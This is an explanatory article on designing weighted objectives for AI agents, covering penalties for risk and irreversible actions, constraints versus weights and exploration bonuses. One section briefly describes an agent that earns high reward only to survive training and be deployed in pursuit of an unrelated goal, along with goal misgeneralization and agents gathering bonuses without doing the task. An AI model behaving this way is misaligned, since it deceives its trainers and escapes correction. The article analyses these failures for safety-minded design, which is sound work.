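# Weighted objectives for AI agents: trading task value against exploration, risk, cost and irreversibility

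## The parts of a weighted objective and how it picks an action

A weighted objective gives an AI agent's behaviour a single score by multiplying each of several measures by a fixed weight and adding the results. The measures usually include how well the agent does its task, how much it learns on the way, and what it risks, spends or destroys. Some engineers train an agent on the score so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Others leave the agent unchanged and compute the score whenever it has to choose what to do next. Both uses appear in current work on agents built from large language models, which run commands, search for information and operate other software for users.

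### Basic vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical ratings of its own behaviour. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. An action is one thing it can do at a given moment, such as running a command or asking the user a question. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action based on what it has observed. In a language-model agent, the policy is mostly the model itself.

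A reward is a number that rates one step. Good plans often begin with steps that earn nothing, so designers judge a policy by its return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. If u₀ is the reward now, u₁ the reward one step later and so on, the return is

u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the arithmetic for γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86 today, and after 17 steps for 0.84. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. One can read the discount as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. Discounting shrinks penalties as well as rewards. If an agent deletes a file and the harm appears a hundred steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves only 37 per cent of the penalty.

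### The general form

The objective has five terms:

J = V + bE − rR − cC − iI

V is the task value, or how well an action or policy does the job the agent was given. The lowercase letters are weights, and each sets how much task value one unit of its term is worth. With i = 0.5, one unit of irreversibility cancels half a unit of task value. V needs no weight because multiplying the whole score by a positive number leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The weights depend on the units, so a designer who switches from recording cost in dollars to cents must divide c by 100 to keep the same objective.

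E is the exploration bonus, extra credit for new or informative experience. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) points out that an agent that maximises expected reward places no intrinsic value on information. In principle, such an agent would not need a bonus if it tracked its own uncertainty and planned over everything it might learn, because it would then explore exactly as much as later rewards justified. That calculation is intractable for any problem of realistic size, and the bonus is a substitute that takes much less computation.

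R is the risk term, a penalty for the chance or severity of bad outcomes. Suppose one option yields 0.5 for certain and another yields 1.5 or −0.5 on the toss of a coin. Both average 0.5. If they are also equally informative, V + bE cannot tell them apart, and only a separate term makes the agent prefer the safe one. (A designer could instead build the aversion into V, by scoring bad outcomes more harshly, but then the trade-off is harder to see and to adjust.)

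C, the cost term, penalises the use of resources such as time, money, tool calls or questions to the user. I, the irreversibility term, penalises changes that nobody can undo or that close off later options. It overlaps with risk but differs from it, because a deletion can go exactly as planned and still be permanent. Each of these terms also needs a measure, and designing one is a separate problem.

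Published objectives seldom include all five terms. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a research agenda for curiosity-driven agents, proposes a discounted sum of learning progress (the rate at which the agent's predictions improve) minus four separately weighted costs, for observation, action, computation and memory. This covers exploration (E) and cost (C), but has no separate term for an assigned task, risk or irreversibility. A shorter formula is no more neutral than a longer one, because leaving out a term has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

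### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent must free space on a nearly full disk. It can move old files to an archive, delete them, or run a clean-up script that nobody has tried. The designer has set b = 0, r = 1, c = 0.5 and i = 0.5.

| Option | Task value V | Learning E | Failure chance R | Cost C | Irreversibility I | Score J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.53 |
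| Delete | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Untried script | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Archiving scores 0.7 − 0.02 − 0.15 − 0 = 0.53. Deleting scores 0.9 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.40 = 0.40, and the script scores 0.6 − 0.20 − 0.10 − 0.25 = 0.05. The agent takes the option with the highest score, so it archives, even though deleting frees more space for less money.

How firmly does it prefer to archive? Leave i open and keep the other weights. Archiving scores 0.53 whatever i is, because it does nothing irreversible. Deleting scores 0.80 − 0.8i. The two are equal when

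i = (0.80 − 0.53) / (0.8 − 0) = 0.27 / 0.8 ≈ 0.34

The agent deletes if the weight is below that value and archives if it is above. This value is the switching weight, the weight at which two options score the same. It equals the difference in gain divided by the difference in penalty. The difference in gain is how far one option leads on everything except the penalty term, and the difference in penalty is how much more of the penalised quantity that option brings.

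The same division gives the bonus at which two actions tie. With b = 0, the script scores 0.48 less than archiving, but it produces 0.8 more learning, so the two tie at b = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. If b is any larger, the agent picks the script, which is ten times as likely to fail as archiving, even though the designer has not changed the risk weight.

A switching weight depends on the values of the other weights. Deleting has a lower cost than archiving, so raising the cost weight c also raises the irreversibility weight i needed to keep the agent from deleting the files. The switching weight for i is about 0.21 when c is 0 and about 0.46 when c is 1. With c at 1, the designer's original i of 0.5 is only slightly above the switching weight, so the agent is close to deleting the files.

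*When Information is Worth the Risk* (Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) proves the rule for robots that map hazardous ground, where the most informative path may also destroy the robot. When one path offers more information but more risk than another, the choice switches when the risk weight equals the difference in information divided by the difference in risk. If one path offers more information and less risk, the robot prefers it at any positive risk weight. The paper also reports simulations that varied only this weight, keeping the planner, the sensors and the robot's way of updating its beliefs fixed. With no risk penalty, the robots reduced uncertainty about the map by 41.7 units on average over 40 deployments and suffered 21.2 losses. With a risk weight of 2, the figures were 38.9 and 16.2. The penalty therefore cut losses by nearly a quarter and information gained by about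 7 per cent. That is a good trade-off in that setting, but the right weight elsewhere depends on what a robot is worth.

Without weights, none of the three disk options is best overall, because each scores highest on at least one term. The Pareto front is the set of policies that can't be improved on one term without getting worse on another. All three options are on it, but a fourth that archived the same files over a slower, more expensive connection would not be.

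A constraint is a limit that a policy must respect however much task value it would gain by exceeding it. If the designer caps irreversibility at 0.6, the agent may not delete the files even with i set to 0, when deletion would otherwise win by 0.80 to 0.53. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) ranks a policy that breaks a constraint below every policy that meets them all, even if the first does better on the remaining objectives. A weight can't guarantee this, because a large enough gain in V can outweigh any finite penalty.

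### The score as a training reward

Training uses the score to update the policy. The methods now common for language-model agents run the agent on the same task several times, score each attempt, and make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the policy doesn't change, so a term affects what the agent learns only when its value differs between attempts.

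Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, used this fact to argue for penalties on the agent's path. A reward based only on the final outcome does not change when the agent runs a destructive shell command that happens not to affect task success, and a model learns nothing from that reward when every attempt fails. They added a penalty each time a rule checker detected such a command. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small model trained on the outcome alone committed 3.7 violations per attempt, compared with 0.7 for one trained with the penalty. Task success was around 10 per cent in both cases, so that experiment shows little about how much the penalty would reduce a competent agent's success. On simpler tasks that the researchers made themselves, success stayed high while violations fell almost to zero.

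They also trained on the penalty without any outcome reward, and success fell to zero in every run. The disk example shows why, since doing nothing scores 0 on all five terms. If V is removed from the formula and b stays at 0, archiving scores −0.17, deleting −0.50 and the script −0.55, so the best action is to leave the disk full.

Bonuses have the opposite problem, because an agent can collect them without doing the task. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a training reward for search agents that includes a bonus for search effort, because an agent may have to try many phrasings before it finds a document. An unconditional bonus would reward pointless searching, so this one stops growing after 30 tool calls and is multiplied by the answer's score. An answer that scores zero therefore gets no bonus. The objective is no longer a plain weighted sum, because the value of a search depends on the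 answer's score.

### The score as a rule for the next action

The alternative is to leave the model's training alone and put a controller in front of it. At each step the controller estimates the terms for every available action, computes the scores and picks the action with the highest. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built one in *Agents' Last Doubt* that chooses between four kinds of action: ask the user, search without changing anything, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. Its score is the chance of success, minus a weighted interaction cost, minus a weighted chance of critical error, which is an irreversible action that goes through without the required authorisation. The critical-error term covers part of what the R and I terms cover in the general form, but it gives an authorised deletion no penalty. I would count the loss regardless of who approved it.

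To collect training data for the controller, Liu and colleagues saved the state of a test environment at 1,036 decision points. At each one they made copies, forced a different kind of action in each copy for one turn, and let the underlying model finish the task. This gave them 3,115 outcomes, including those of actions the agent would never have taken on its own. They found that predicting outcomes well was not enough, because the options often differ by little and a small error can reverse their order. In the disk example, estimating the irreversibility of deleting at 0.5 instead of 0.8 raises the score for deleting to 0.55, so the agent deletes the files. They therefore also trained the controller directly on the gaps between options, which improved its choices. The best gain on whole tasks was modest, 0.0575 on the benchmark's overall score.

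Their controller also hands control back to the model after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row, for a reason that applies to any score of this sort. V has to reflect everything that follows the action, not just its immediate effect, and the training data covers only cases where the controller steps in once and the model then carries on as usual. The more often the controller overrides the model, the less those estimates apply.

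The objective can also include an exploration bonus at this stage. *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that keeps a library of procedures and scores each by its expected reward, minus the expected loss from failure, plus a weighted measure of uncertainty about its track record. The uncertainty term dominates early on, which leads the agent to explore, but expected reward becomes the main factor as evidence accumulates.

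Scoring at action time lets an operator change a weight and see the effect on the next choice, without retraining. But the terms are estimates, and bad estimates make the weights nearly meaningless. In *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the language model itself estimated the gain and uncertainty of each possible step in answering a question. Its estimates of gain correlated only weakly with the quality of the final answer (0.15), and its estimates of uncertainty hardly at all (0.01). The controller that used these estimates, with its default cost measure, scored 0.236 on answer quality and used 1,294 tokens per question, while a model left to reason and search freely scored 0.266 and used 547. The controller made each decision open to inspection, but on these figures it did worse on both answer quality and token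 use, which it was meant to balance.

### Why a trained agent need not pursue its score

A controller that computes J at every step uses J to choose its actions. An agent trained with J as its reward is not guaranteed to do the same, because the reward changes the policy during training, and the agent then acts from that policy rather than from the formula. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, says that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, an agent rewarded for picking up litter may learn routines for spotting and grabbing litter without caring about the reward itself.

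Which routines survive training depends on how they behave, and quite different routines can behave alike. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward adds up passed tests and a rating from another model. An agent would score as well as possible if it sought reward for its own sake, if it had an unrelated long-term goal and earned high reward in order to survive training and be deployed, or if it had a patchwork of narrower habits that happen to produce the right behaviour. The reward can't distinguish these agents because it depends only on what they do. They may behave differently in situations that training did not contain.

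*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls one form of this goal misgeneralization: in a new setting, the agent still acts capably, but as if it were maximising a different reward from the one intended. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows theoretically that this failure is possible whenever training only approximately maximises expected value, which is always the case in practice.

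To extend the invented case, suppose a designer trains the disk agent on J, and the archive has free space in every training task. The agent learns to archive, but it may have learned either to avoid permanent losses or just to call the archive command whenever a disk fills up. Both score 0.53 in every training task, and they behave differently once the archive is full. The designer would need to test the agent to find out which it learned, because the value of i in the training reward doesn't determine this.

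## Deciding whether a weighted sum can express the trade-off

A weighted sum fixes the rate at which each term trades against the others. In the disk example, with i at 0.5, the agent deletes the files as soon as deletion is worth more than 1.03 in task value. The rate is also the same at every level, so the tenth unit of harm lowers the score by as much as the first. Many trade-offs work this way, but a designer who would accept a little harm for a decent result and refuse a lot of harm for a better one may find that no set of weights expresses this preference.

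### A policy that no weight selects

In this example with three policies, harm stands for any penalised term. Policy A achieves 10 units of task value and does 10 units of harm. B achieves 4 and does 5. C does nothing, so it has 0 of each. With a weight of w on harm, A scores 10 − 10w, B scores 4 − 5w and C scores 0.

B beats A only if w is above 1.2, and B beats C only if w is below 0.8. No weight meets both conditions, so B never wins. The agent follows A when w is below 1 and C when w is above 1. A designer who finds the agent too harmful at w = 0.9 and raises the weight to 1.1 gets an agent that does no work.

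B is still on the Pareto front, because A does more harm and C gets less done. Someone who can tolerate 5 units of harm but not 10 would want B. But no weight makes B win, because it lies below the straight line from C to A on a graph of task value against harm. At 5 units of harm, the line is at a task value of 5, and B achieves only 4. If B achieved 6, it would win at any weight between 0.8 and 1.2.

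Roijers and colleagues define the convex hull as the set of policies that score highest under at least one set of weights, and it can be smaller than the Pareto front. In their example, the owner of mining equipment can send it to a site with one mineral, a site with a second mineral, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, even if no pair of mineral prices makes that site the most valuable.

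The same thing can happen when the choice is continuous. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with one adjustable number x between 0 and π/2. The task loss is cos x, the harm is sin x, and the aim is to minimize the loss while keeping harm at or below a limit ε. Loss falls and harm rises as x grows, so the best choice is x = arcsin ε, where harm equals the limit and the loss is √(1 − ε²). For a limit of 0.5, x is about 0.52 and the loss is about 0.87.

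Replacing the limit with a weight c means minimising cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where harm is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, where there is no harm but the loss is at its maximum. At c = 1, both ends give the same minimum. Plotted against x, the sum is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end or the other. Constrained optimisation associates a particular weight with the limit, ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58 here. With that weight, the weighted sum is largest at the wanted solution, x = 0.52, so minimising it ranks that solution last.

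Ramirez and colleagues also prove that the right weight recovers the constrained solution when loss and harm are both convex, or bowl-shaped. Training a neural network rarely meets that condition. The condition is also hard to check, because a designer would have to know the shape of the trade-off near the limit, which requires solving the constrained problem first.

### Averages and single runs

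In theory, an agent can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to choose between A and C. It then gets 5 units of task value and 5 of harm on average, which is better than B, so there is no reason to want B if only averages matter. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result of this kind. For discounted problems with stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state), the set of achievable returns is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable.

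Whether averages are all that matters depends on the kind of harm. For delay or money, 10 units one day and none the next is about the same as 5 on both days. But if 10 units means destroying a customer's only copy of their records, half of the customers lose them permanently, and leaving the other half's records alone doesn't make up for that. An agent may also face the choice only once, in which case no one experiences the average outcome.

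The weighted sum never scores the coin toss above both A and C either. At w = 1 the agent is indifferent between A, C and every mixture of them, and at any other weight either A or C scores highest. A controller that always takes the highest-scoring action never mixes them.

### What an ordinary reward can express

If a weighted sum can't express the trade-off, a designer might hope that another reward can. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied which goals can be expressed by ordinary rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They counted a reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks all possible policies in the same order as the goal does.

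Their first theorem concerns goals that combine several returns, such as task value and harm. If any single step-by-step reward reproduces the goal's ranking of policies, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So if no weighted sum works, no other step-by-step reward will either. The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is the sum of each state-action pair's reward times how often the policy visits that pair, with later visits discounted. Every return is therefore a linear function of the visit frequencies. If the single reward's return depends only on the original returns, it must be a linear function of them, which is a weighted sum.

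Four natural goals fail this test:

- a strict priority, where the second objective only breaks ties on the first;
- max-min, which judges a policy by its worst objective;
- counting how many objectives reach a set threshold;
- maximising one objective subject to a limit on another.

The exceptions are degenerate, such as a limit that every policy already meets. A reward that depends only on the current step can't express max-min, because the right choice between two kinds of reward depends on which kind the agent has collected less of so far.

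The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result about groups of people in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group has a utility function and the group has its own. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member's expected utility is the same under both, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The objectives take the place of the people in Skalse and Abate's theorem. Their theorem is not a special case of Harsanyi's, because he assumed a finite set of outcomes and considered every lottery over them, while an agent may have infinitely many possible histories and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries.

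A policy that always delivers 5 units of task value and 5 of harm has the same expected values as the coin toss between A and C, so Harsanyi's condition requires a designer to be indifferent between the two. A designer who thinks a certain, bearable loss is better than an even chance of ruin should reject that condition, and without it the argument for adding the terms fails.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the demand that the reward reproduce the whole ranking. A weaker demand is that one given policy should come out as optimal. The problem is then trivial, as Skalse and Abate show: give a reward of 0 when the agent does what that policy would do, and −1 when it does anything else. This works for any policy that takes one fixed action in each state. But the designer has to know the right action in every state beforehand, and then there is little left for the agent to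 learn. (Some goals escape even this. No reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.)

Skalse and Abate defend the stronger requirement by arguing that training seldom finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to order the imperfect ones correctly. That seems right, but it supports only the somewhat weaker requirement that the reward correctly order the policies training will actually compare, rather than every conceivable pair. Skalse and Abate also leave open how much would be lost by using an approximate reward. The theorem matters less for a controller that chooses from a short list of actions. In the three-policy example, any weight above 1.2 gives the order C, B, A, the same order as a strict priority on avoiding harm.

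The second theorem is about the preference for safe options over gambles. Economists usually model this preference by applying a concave function to the total, so that each further gain counts for less as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can't imitate this when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is. If two rewards put all conceivable histories in the same order, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, which rules out a concave curve. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already gained, but an ordinary reward depends only on the current step.

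They allow an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where only one history leads to each state. They set it aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not carry over to other environments. But this exception may be the normal case for language-model agents. If the agent's state is the full transcript of what it has done, each state has exactly one history, and a trainer who scores the finished transcript can add up the harm and apply any function to the total. The first theorem still holds, because it applies to goals defined on averages whatever the state contains.

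The third theorem covers instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can satisfy this without ever going back. For any one environment, a designer can write an equivalent reward by penalising the states from which the agent can't return. But no single reward works across all environments, except where the instruction doesn't really depend on what is possible. A fixed table of penalties therefore can't express the irreversibility term in general, and the agent needs some estimate of which states it can still reach. Skalse and Abate sketch but do not implement a method in which the agent learns how well it could get back to the start from each state, and earns its task reward only to the extent that it still can.

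### Other ways to combine the terms

Some of the alternatives do select B:

| Form | How it is set | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | any weight w on harm | A if w < 1, C if w > 1 |
| Constraint | at most 5 units of harm in any run | B |
| Strict priority | least harm first, then task value | C |
| Threshold, then priority | harm of 5 or less is good enough, then task value | B |
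| Max-min | the lower of task value and (10 − harm) | B |
| Curved penalty | task value − 0.1 × harm² | B |

A constraint is the most direct alternative to a weighted sum. By moving the limit, a designer can reach every trade-off on the Pareto front, including those that a weighted sum misses. The limit is also in the units of the harm, so anyone can check whether the agent stays within it. Ramirez and colleagues argue that constraints improve accountability, which I think is the strongest part of their case. Lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, but relaxing a stated limit on unsafe responses is a visible decision that somebody has to defend.

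Constraints have drawbacks too. They don't penalize harm within the limit, so with a limit of 5 the agent prefers 4 units of task value with 5 of harm to 3.9 units with none. An agent that respects the limit in training may break it on new cases. Training is also more delicate. On the cos/sin problem, a method that adjusts the weight automatically settles on the right answer only if the designer damps the adjustments. It also matters whether the limit applies to average harm or to the harm in each run. The coin toss between A and C satisfies a limit of 5 on average harm and gets more done than B, so a designer who wants B has to limit the harm in each run.

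A strict priority on avoiding harm selects C, because any reduction in harm outranks any amount of task value. Task value then affects the choice only when two options tie exactly on harm, which rarely happens with estimated quantities. Adding a threshold fixes this: B and C both count as harmless enough, A doesn't, and task value decides between B and C.

Max-min doesn't need a weight, but it does require task value and harm to share a scale and a zero point. In the table, it compares task value with 10 − harm and chooses B, whose lower figure is 4, while A and C each have a 0. If the designer records harm as a negative number instead, the lowest figures are −10 for A, −5 for B and 0 for C, so the agent chooses C and does nothing. The designer still has to judge how harm compares with task value, but does so by choosing the zero point instead of a weight.

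With a curved penalty, each further unit of harm lowers the score more than the last. If the penalty is k × harm², B scores highest for any k between 0.08 and 0.16. At k = 0.1, B scores 1.5, while A and C score 0. The designer should apply the curve to the harm in each run, because applying it to average harm would give the coin toss a score of 2.5, above B's 1.5.

Soft maximin is a family of curved scores that lie somewhere between a plain sum and max-min. Skalse and Abate give one version for objectives J₁ to Jₖ:

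(J₁e^(−αJ₁) + … + Jₖe^(−αJₖ)) / (e^(−αJ₁) + … + e^(−αJₖ))

At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the lowest of the objectives. If the two objectives are task value and 10 − harm, the average is 5 for A and C and 4.5 for B. At α = 0.1, A and C drop to about 2.7 while B stays near 4.5. However, improving an objective can lower the score. With α = 1, a policy with values of 0 and 1 scores 0.27, but one with values of 0 and 10 scores almost 0. Applying a separate, always-increasing curve to each objective and adding the results avoids this problem.

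A commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, objected that all of these are still single objectives, only more complicated ones. The commenter is right about a controller that computes a score and picks the best action. The difference matters more for training because, by Skalse and Abate's first theorem, a non-linear combination of average returns is not equivalent to any ordinary reward. The commenter also noted that keeping the terms separate for as long as possible lets people inspect them and change how they combine while the agent is running.

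A designer can also keep the terms separate during the search. Kaushik, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2018) did this for simulated robot arms in *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards*. They treated novelty, reward and the accuracy of the robot's model of its own movements as three objectives, searched for the whole Pareto front, and only then picked a policy to try. They did so because choosing weights takes a lot of trial and error and a weighted sum misses some of the best trade-offs. Keeping the terms separate also helps when a person makes the final choice. Roijers and colleagues point out that people find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to put numbers on hypothetical trade-offs. The list of alternatives has to come from the Pareto front, because software that keeps only the policies that win under some set of weights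 discards B before anyone sees it.

### The bottle-carrying experiments

*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) compares several of these forms in four small grid worlds. In UnbreakableBottles and BreakableBottles, an agent carries up to two bottles at a time along a corridor. On each tile between the ends, an agent holding two bottles has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one. It can pick the bottle up again in UnbreakableBottles, but in BreakableBottles the bottle breaks permanently. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way. It can shove the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take more steps and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. In Doors, the agent can take a short cut through two doors, which it should close behind it.

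The soft maximin agent applied a nonlinear function to its estimate of each objective before adding the results. A gain of x counted as ln(x + 1) and a loss of x as 1 − eˣ, so a gain of 5 counted as 1.8 and a loss of 5 as −147. The experiments compared this agent with a plain sum and with a thresholded agent, which turned to the task only after making sure that harm was acceptable. The table gives average scores over 5,000 episodes of learning, repeated 100 times. It also includes a plain sum from the same experiments with the harm signal multiplied by 100.

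| World | Plain sum | Plain sum, harm × 100 | Thresholded | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 6.05 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.76 | 27.42 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.86 | 10.76 | −10.29 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.95 | 3.87 | 4.38 |

Smith and colleagues emphasise that soft maximin learned faster than the thresholded agent in BreakableBottles. By the end of training, the best of the new functions and the thresholded agent differed little, so the advantage was in making fewer mistakes during training, which matters if the agent learns in the real world. In Sokoban, however, soft maximin did far worse than the thresholded agent. Scale seems to have been the cause, because multiplying the harm signal by 10 raised soft maximin's score from −10.29 to 10.92. Even with curved terms, the designer still had to set their relative sizes.

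The plain sum did much better when the harm signal was multiplied by 100. It matched or beat the thresholded agent's original scores in all four worlds and came close to soft maximin in BreakableBottles. Choosing that multiplier with hindsight favors the plain sum, but much of the apparent difference between the forms was still a difference in weights. The experiments also couldn't have shown the main weakness of a weighted sum. Their overall score was itself a weighted combination of task performance and harm, so a policy like B would not have come out on top.

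The thresholded agent's slow start in BreakableBottles shows a danger of giving safety priority. While it was still exploring, an agent holding two bottles could not set one down, and every step towards the goal risked a drop. The agent gave no weight to finishing the delivery while its harm threshold was at stake, so it sometimes stalled. It recovered as it explored less and the risk of a stray move fell. The problem could be worse with many objectives, since almost any action might breach some threshold. Smith and colleagues suggest in their essay that such a stall may be a good time to ask a human.

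### The case for a plain sum

A plain sum is easy to use because it turns several rewards into one at each step, so standard training methods work without modification. With a non-linear combination, the agent may have to remember what it has gained so far, and adding that record to the state can make the problem far larger. A sum is also the right form when the exchange rates are real. In the mining example with market prices, the value of a load is the total of each mineral's price multiplied by its quantity. Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed penalties for firm requirements but accept them for soft preferences and for quantities with no obvious threshold. A hard limit in those cases would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants.

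More recently, Ambadkar and colleagues defended linear methods, arguing that when these methods find poor trade-offs, the cause is often that training combines the objectives too early. If an action is better than expected on one objective and worse on another, adding the two signals at the start cancels much of the information. In their tests, objectives pulled in opposite directions in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps, and early addition removed 60 to 65 per cent of the signal's strength. Their method computes a separate update for each objective, limits the size of each, and only then applies the weights. Without the limit or some other non-linear step before the weighting, combining the objectives late would give the same result as combining them early. They also train the agent to behave differently when the weights differ.

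On a simulated walking robot with two objectives, the paper's method found trade-offs covering 2.88 units of a standard measure of range and quality, compared with 1.17 for the best earlier method. On a simulated humanoid, the figures were 4.03 and 2.08. These gains are a reason to check the training method before concluding that the weighted sum is the problem. But policies like B remain out of reach, and the paper states that linear methods, including its own, can't recover the parts of a front that curve inward.

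### Choosing a form

Before choosing weights, a designer can write down a few imagined outcomes like A, B and C, rank them by hand and look for weights that give the same ranking. If no such weights exist, the designer must either use another form of objective or decide that the ranking was mistaken. This test takes little effort, and it should include some extreme outcomes because fixed weights are most likely to give unacceptable results there.

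The designer can then choose how to handle each term separately. If some amount of a harm is unacceptable whatever the agent achieves, a constraint should keep the harm below that amount, and if the harm is permanent, the constraint should apply to every run. If no such amount exists and the tenth unit of harm matters about as much as the first, a weighted term is enough. If later units matter more but there is no natural cut-off, a curved penalty on the run's total harm fits better. A designer who can't answer these questions in the abstract should train several policies and choose between them.

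For the five-term objective, this usually leaves cost and the exploration bonus in the sum and puts a limit on serious irreversible harm. The irreversibility term should still keep its weight in the sum, because otherwise the agent ignores every irreversible loss below the limit. The designer also has to decide what the agent does when every available action would break the limit. Stopping to ask the user is a sensible default if waiting is safe.

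## Choosing an exploration bonus

An exploration bonus needs a measure of how new or informative an experience is. Common measures can rank the same two actions in opposite orders, so the choice of measure matters as much as the weight b. Whether the agent needs a bonus at all depends on how often it would succeed without one.

### Why a task reward can leave an agent stuck

Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, and gives a reward of 1 only at the end. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, because 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. Until the first success, every attempt scores 0, so training doesn't change the agent.

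In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) started an agent in the room farthest from the goal in a nine-room simulated maze. When they rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal, it didn't find the goal in any trial. When they added a bonus for observations that the agent predicted badly, it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

More frequent rewards can mislead an agent. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, imagines a baby who wants a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. If the baby just tries to get closer to the sweets, it crawls to the foot of the cupboard and stretches out an arm but can't reach them. It would do better to forget the sweets for a while and play, because by playing it eventually learns to walk, push chairs and climb on them.

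Language models start with far more knowledge than a baby or a maze agent. If a model already succeeds on some of its attempts, it can learn from the task reward, so the case for a bonus is weaker.

### Visit counts and prediction error

In this invented example, an agent finds a fair coin and a switch that always turns on a lamp. It records "heads" and "lamp on" as 1. Its model predicts 0.5 for the first press of the switch, then moves its prediction halfway towards the result after each press. For the coin it always predicts 0.5, which is the best possible prediction. The table shows the reward from each of four exploration bonuses.

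| Bonus | Switch, 1st press | Switch, 2nd press | Switch, 4th press | Coin, 1st toss | Coin, 100th toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Learning progress | 0.188 | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected information gain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The count bonus is

E = 1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, including this visit. It pays for going where the agent has seldom been, and it fades with repetition whether or not the agent has learned anything. The coin therefore earns as much as the switch.

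Bonuses based on counts have a firm theoretical basis when an agent chooses repeatedly from a short list of actions. The classic rule, restated in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), provably finds the best action efficiently. It adds √(2 log t / n) to the estimated reward of an action tried n times in t trials. After 100 trials, the bonus is 1.52 for an action tried 4 times and 0.43 for one tried 50 times.

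But counts are of little use when states rarely recur. If a language-model agent's state is its full transcript, every state is new, so every count is 1 and the bonus is the same everywhere. A clock on the screen also makes every state new. One remedy is a pseudo-count, which lets similar states share a count by estimating how familiar an observation is from how much a predictive model's probability for it changes after the model is trained on it again.

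The prediction-error bonus is

E = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ(xₜ₊₁) is a numerical summary of the next observation and f(xₜ, aₜ) is the model's prediction of it from the current observation and action. It pays for results that the model gets wrong. For the switch, it fades as the model learns.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons a model can be wrong: too little data, randomness in the outcome, a model that is too limited or lacks the necessary information, and training that fails to find the best model available. Only the first is a good reason to explore.

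### The noisy television and learning progress

The coin produces a bonus of 0.25 on every toss, and the bonus never shrinks. An agent that maximises prediction error can therefore spend its time on randomness that it will never learn to predict. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves it.

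In the maze study, Burda and colleagues added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. The agent learned far more slowly, although in some of the longest runs it eventually reached the goal consistently. Rotating advertisements or random-looking identifiers in a log file can be just as unpredictable to an agent that lacks the relevant information, even if they aren't truly random.

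In two 1991 papers, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both the problematic bonus, which rewards prediction error, and a remedy, which rewards reductions in that error. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) restates the remedy as the model's error on an observation before learning from it, minus its error on the same observation afterwards. The coin should then stop producing a bonus, because practice doesn't make it more predictable.

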